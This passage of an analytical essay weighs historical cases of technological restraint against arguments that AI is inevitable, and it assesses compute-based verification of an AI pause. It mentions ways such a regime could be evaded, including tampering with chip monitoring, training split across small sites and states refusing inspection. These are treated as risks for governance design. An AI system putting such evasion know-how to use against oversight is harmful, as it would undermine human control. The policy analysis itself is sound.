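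Heninger's nuclear power study, also for AI Impacts, compares countries. France generates 70% of its electricity from nuclear power, while Italy closed its plants after a referendum in 1987 and voted against new ones by 94% in 2011. The United States held back nuclear power without a national ban. Stricter safety rules, some of which changed while plants were under construction, made reactors begun in the late 1970s nine times as expensive as those of the 1960s. The $16 billion in the table is based on the assumptions that better regulation would make nuclear power $20 per megawatt-hour cheaper than coal and that nuclear power would replace coal for a fifth of American electricity. If nuclear power replaced natural gas instead, the direct saving would be marginal.

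In a human challenge trial, researchers give volunteers a candidate vaccine or a placebo and then infect them, so that they don't have to wait for natural infections (Steuwer 2024, *The Challenge for Coronavirus Vaccine Testing*). Researchers ran no such trial of a COVID-19 vaccine until regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route. The estimate in the table, from AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, is higher than the one in Korzekwa (2023), *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, which is many thousands of lives and billions or trillions of dollars. Korzekwa suggests that ethics boards were cautious because people would blame them for a trial that went wrong but hardly thank them for one that went well.

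These studies also make the test of feasibility and cost harder to apply. American utilities could truthfully say that new reactors were too expensive, although regulators had caused much of the expense. Opponents of geoengineering say that nobody has shown it to be safe, but they also oppose the experiments that could provide the evidence. Restraint can make a technology impractical, and someone who later reads only the final cost estimate would think the technology was dropped because of its cost and miss the restraint that raised it.

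Korzekwa's main doubt about all three cases is that it is unclear who could have captured the value. An earlier vaccine would have saved many lives, but Pfizer and Moderna might not have earned much more from it. Most of the benefit of replacing coal would go to people whose lungs would be healthier, rather than to the builders of power stations. The temptation might therefore have been closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion. This seriously weakens the cases as evidence of restraint, because a government or company that passes up a benefit to everyone else has not resisted much. For geoengineering, the best reply is that large countries would each have a substantial net gain, by Heninger's estimate.

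Nuclear power also shows that such decisions can be reversed. Japan shut down all its reactors after the Fukushima accident and later restarted some of them. *America's AI Future Rests on Nuclear Power* (Jamison, 2026) describes how, by June 2026, some of the world's largest technology companies were turning to nuclear power to supply their data centres.

### What would a fair sample look like?

None of these collections can show how common restraint is, because their compilers searched for examples of it. AI Impacts found candidates for its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* by brainstorming, asking other people and searching related writing. That is a sensible way to learn how restraint happens, but it will miss obscure cases and leave out the technologies that people built.

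A fair sample would start from lists that people drew up before they knew the outcome. A historian could take the technologies that military planners, research agencies and engineering journals listed as promising in 1950, draw a random sample, and follow each one to the present. The sample would contain successes, failures and abandoned projects in roughly their true proportions, at least among ideas that somebody wrote down. Checking each technology at several dates would distinguish lasting restraint from delay.

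The historian would then need to establish from the archives why each project ended. Bleek's paper on nuclear weapons is a useful model because it gives reasons and documents for each classification, offers plausible alternatives, and notes where other scholars disagree. Because hindsight affects judgements of feasibility, engineers should assess each project from papers written before the decision, without being told what happened next. Other researchers could separately judge how much the decision-makers themselves stood to gain.

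Some files will be missing or still secret, and guessing what they contained would bring back the original problem, so it would be better to report a range. If people built 60 of 100 feasible and tempting technologies and demonstrably gave up 20, and the fate of the other 20 was unclear from the archives, the true share given up would be between 20% and 40%.

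## Is AI's inevitability overstated, and what follows for a pause?

Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired a series of US Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024, said of some experts' wish to pause AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen." He compared the industry to a gold rush with no rules and few law enforcers. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed the six hearings, which included 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses. She found that industry witnesses frequently described AI as unavoidable, and that senators took up the idea. William Dally, chief scientist at the chipmaker NVIDIA, told the senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle."

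Leach argues that the belief that AI is inevitable leads senators to rule out laws that would slow it. Her evidence shows people voicing the belief, but not how much it influences them. Senator Cory Booker used the genie metaphor at the first hearing and Dally used it at the third, so Booker cannot have picked it up from Dally's testimony. Blumenthal doubted a pause partly because there were no rules, and Congress could change that. Unlike a study of testimony, an experiment could measure the belief's effect by giving some people good reasons to think AI can be stopped, giving others none, and comparing their support for regulation.

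Leach also sees a contradiction in the industry's case, because its representatives call AI unstoppable but warn that heavy regulation would stall it. The two claims are compatible if AI is unstoppable worldwide but America could easily lose its lead. Dally's reference to "preserving the U.S. lead" suggests he had something like this in mind.

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) cites a study by Bareis and Katzenbach of AI policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, all of which presented AI as inevitable. Bareis and Katzenbach think such statements are partly self-fulfilling, because governments that have promised and invested a great deal then need results.

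### What the belief rests on

There are at least four grounds for thinking AI is inevitable: the record of past technologies, competition between firms and states, Bostrom's completion conjecture, and the theory that inventions arrive in a fixed order. Cases of restraint that are missing from the record or misread directly weaken only the first.

Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, developed an account in his doctoral work of how competition drives groups to adopt technology. He told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that a new technology merely opens a door, and "it's military–economic competition that forces us through." In his view, most groups can ignore an invention for a while, but once one group gains an advantage from it, the others must adopt it or lose resources to that group.

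Dafoe's main example is Japan. By his account, the Tokugawa shoguns gathered the country's gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns, until the skill was lost. Even if the ban was less complete than that, Commodore Perry clearly ended Japan's freedom to choose in 1853, when he arrived with American steamships, demonstrated his cannon and promised to return with more ships. Within a few decades Japan had industrialised. Finding many more bans like this one would not weaken Dafoe's argument, since he could reply that each lasted only until a stronger rival arrived.

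Dafoe's account has limits. He says that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era. Such competition also pushes people towards a technology only if building it leaves the builder better off, which may not be true of a very dangerous technology. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, makes this point with simple games in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022).

In these games, each of two players decides whether to build. Building costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes ten units from the other. If anyone builds, there is also a probability *p* that everything is destroyed, which costs each player ten units. Grace works through the cases where *p* is 0, 50% and 100%. The general payoffs to the first player are:

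| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 0 | −10 |
| **Build** | 9 − 20*p* | −1 − 10*p* |

When *p* is below 45%, building is better whatever the rival does, as in an ordinary arms race. When it is above 90%, building is always worse. Between those values, each player does best to copy the other. At 50%, for instance, building alone yields −1, worse than the 0 from both holding back. But if the rival builds, building yields −6 and holding back yields −10. The players can therefore both hold back if they trust each other, but otherwise both will build.

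Grace reports that the median machine learning researcher put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5–10%, which is well within the range where both players in this game race. However, the units are invented, and Grace points out that human extinction would be far more than ten times as bad as the cost of building AI. If each player lost 170 units from destruction instead of ten, mutual restraint would become stable once the risk rose just above 5%. Competition therefore makes AI hard to stop if governments and companies think the risk is small or care mostly about beating each other. If they come to think the risk is large, the same self-interest could support a pause, provided each could see that the others were keeping to it.

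### Does "eventually" rule out a long delay?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom conjectured that unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. This "technological completion conjecture" sets no deadline. A weapon that a government turned down in 1960 is not a counterexample, because someone may build it in 2160. Correcting the historical record therefore can't refute the conjecture. But the conjecture also gives no reason to think that a pause of twenty years, or even a hundred, must fail.

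Restraint in Maas's sense has no set end date, so it could last for generations and still end as Bostrom expects. Grace suspects that people who think about AI risk often overlook this and treat a delay that can't last forever as no delay at all. She adds that Bostrom describes the common argument that blocking research is futile, but seems to reject it.

A stronger claim is that technologies arrive in roughly the same order whatever anyone decides. The founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, defend this claim in *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025). They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley and argue that barriers put in its way "will only delay the inevitable". Part of their evidence is simultaneous discovery. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently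 found the same process for smelting aluminium, and lawyers for rival inventors filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876. The founders also point to isolated societies that arrived at the same inventions. When the Spanish reached Mexico in 1519, they found a civilisation with irrigation, street grids, bureaucracies and the number zero.

Lists of simultaneous discoveries, like lists of restraint, leave out the cases that turned out differently. Matt Clancy, who writes a newsletter on innovation research, tentatively concluded that about 2–3% of scientific discoveries are simultaneous and that an invention has perhaps an 8% chance of being reinvented within a decade, according to an article quoted by the blog (Roughly) Daily. These rates are much lower than the famous examples suggest. But they may understate how replaceable inventors are, since people who hear that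 a problem has been solved usually stop working on it. For example, Héroult might never have finished if Hall had published two years earlier.

In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago attacks the evidence from isolated societies. The Aztecs put wheels on toys but did not use them for transport. The usual explanation is that they lacked draught animals, but Drago replies that the slaves who already carried their goods could have used wheelbarrows and handcarts. The ancient Greeks built a mechanical computer to track the heavens, and nobody made anything as complex again for more than a thousand years. Like the flying shuttle, these examples show long delays between an idea and its use, but nobody in them decided to give anything up.

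Drago mainly objects that Mechanize's thesis can't be proved wrong. Barnett and colleagues concede that governments have regulated nuclear energy heavily, but attribute this to the availability of coal, gas and other substitutes. They call human cloning a genuine counterexample, but add that it would take decades to give anyone much of an advantage. They claim only that people cannot forgo technologies with quick and overwhelming advantages. Drago complains that this lets them dismiss any unbuilt technology as not advantageous enough. Researchers could still test the narrower claim by having experts rate each technology's advantages without knowing whether it was built. The evidence from nuclear weapons, which Mechanize treats as the true test, is mixed, since the weapons exist but most of the states that considered building them stopped.

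Clancy's own view lies between these two positions. In *Are Technologies Inevitable?* (Clancy), he argues that history strongly affects which inventions people make and when. Inventors combine existing parts, the number of possible combinations is enormous, and people explore them haphazardly. A technology that gets an early lead, often by chance, attracts more investment and pulls further ahead. But useful combinations may be rare, researchers can reach the same laws of nature by many routes, and human inventors, unlike biological evolution, can look ahead. He concludes that policy can probably do a lot to change the timing, order and details of technologies, though major kinds of technology will tend to appear eventually. This counts against hopes of preventing advanced AI permanently, but a pause is mainly an attempt to change its timing.

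### How does AI compare with past cases?

In his Verfassungsblog essay, Maas names three features that seem to have helped actors give up a technology on their own, and finds them absent or weaker in AI. The first was a long development path with an uncertain payoff and nothing to sell along the way. A nuclear-powered aircraft would have been no use until it flew, whereas AI companies can sell each model while they develop the next. The second was control by a single institution. A Soviet committee could end OGAS, an early plan for a national computer network, but no single body controls AI. The third was public aversion. Grace cites a survey in which Britons were more worried than excited by six of eight common visions of AI. They also felt they had no control over its development, so their worry may not lead them to put pressure on anyone. Maas adds that AI lacks many of the features that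 made joint bans on weapons possible.

Sandberg's examples are no more encouraging, since few people wanted human clones or blinding lasers. If bans work best where demand is low, AI is a poor candidate for one.

Grace is more hopeful, because she thinks economic forces are weaker than people assume. Her examples include vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of these vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s. Countries have also barely pursued genetic modification of humans, even though it might make them more competitive, and they held back without first signing a treaty. Chinese authorities imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies. Even without deliberate opposition, useful work can wait for years. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious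 effort to turn it into a drug until 1939.

This is good evidence that valuable technologies can be slow to arrive, but weaker evidence about AI. Grace and her colleagues searched for examples of slowness. Also, most of the benefit of a strep vaccine would have gone to patients, whereas AI developers expect to keep a large share of the gains themselves. Gene editing is a closer comparison, but a country that allowed it would have to wait a generation for any competitive benefit.

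Grace also doubts that slowing AI requires a world government. Scientists, funders and companies can refuse certain work because they dislike the risk or because their colleagues would condemn them, and several countries can adopt similar rules for similar reasons. She guesses that persuading the ten most important leaders of AI labs would produce "a decent slow-down", though she admits she has little evidence.

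### Chips and data centres

AI is in one way easier to control than many earlier technologies. Training an advanced model takes a great many specialised chips, which come from a few factories and mostly go to a few large data centres. In *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (not Matthew Barnett of Mechanize) examines how long this advantage could last.

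He describes an international agreement under which governments would prohibit any training run that used more than a set amount of computing power. They would move every large cluster of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, and restrict research that made the limit easier to evade. Each state would let others check its compliance. Existing AI systems could continue running, so governments would keep the benefits they already had.

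The argument depends on the difference between training a model and running it. A leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Inspectors might find every site that could train one, but they could hardly find every small cluster that could run a copy. Mechanize notes that American controls on strong encryption in the 1990s collapsed within five years as the software spread over the internet. A trained model would be about as hard to contain, since even the largest openly available models take up only about a terabyte, and no state could prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy. Peter Barnett therefore wants governments to act before anyone trains a catastrophically dangerous model, which for him includes one that could substantially help to build such a model.

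In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the same institute, thought that restraint by the leading developers would only delay disaster. Grace quotes him as writing that "GPUs are everywhere", referring to the chips that train AI, and that published research kept making them more useful. Peter Barnett answers that scattered chips matter less as long as most of the computing power is in large data centres, but he shares the worry about research. Estimates of how fast better methods reduce the computing needed for a given ability range from three-fold to 60-fold a year. A training run that needed 100,000 chips would need only 100 of the same chips after a little over six years at the slower rate, or about 20 months at the faster one. A limit on computing that ignored research would soon be ineffective, and Barnett thinks that restraint lasting more than a few months would require some restrictions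 on research too.

He lists 15 developments that could end the opportunity and judges how reversible each one is:

- **Almost impossible to reverse (five):** better training methods, new kinds of AI that need less computing, and the creation or release of dangerous models, including ones that act autonomously.
- **Difficult (six):** chips spreading beyond the reach of inspectors, a less concentrated supply chain, training split across many small sites, failed limits on research, economic dependence on AI, and geopolitical change.
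- **Reversible (four):** tampering with chip monitoring, the political influence of AI companies, states refusing inspection, and a lack of enforcement.

Most of the political obstacles are reversible. A government that refuses inspectors one year can admit them the next. More efficient ways to train a model are not reversible, because researchers can't unlearn them. The problems that people most often cite to argue that AI is inevitable are therefore among the easier ones to undo, though they are still large. Dafoe would expect military sites to be the hardest to open, and Peter Barnett agrees that states may refuse to show rivals the chips in their secret data centres. Barnett also says that a state slowing down alone risks falling behind, so lasting restraint of almost any kind would need verification across borders. He makes a good case that inspectors could check a pause, but it is unclear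 whether governments would agree to one.

### Anthropic's delay in 2026

Two decisions by Anthropic, a leading AI company, show what a single firm can and can't do. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, a decision that critics cited in a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety that November. On Dafoe's account, one would expect this of a company with strong rivals. But competition had evidently left Anthropic some room to wait. Later that November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

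Anthropic's delay probably gave the world very little extra time. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project modelled its effect in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about a day for every two or three weeks that Anthropic waited. The company continued its smaller-scale research in the meantime, and nothing obliged its competitors to wait.

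Anthropic only delayed training the model and expected to start in January, so its decision was not restraint in Maas's sense. The decision is therefore weak evidence that anyone would give up advanced AI. It is also weak evidence that a general pause would fail, because the small estimated effect is for one company acting alone. The agreement that Peter Barnett describes would also limit Anthropic's rivals, so no company could get ahead by training while the others waited unless it evaded the inspectors.
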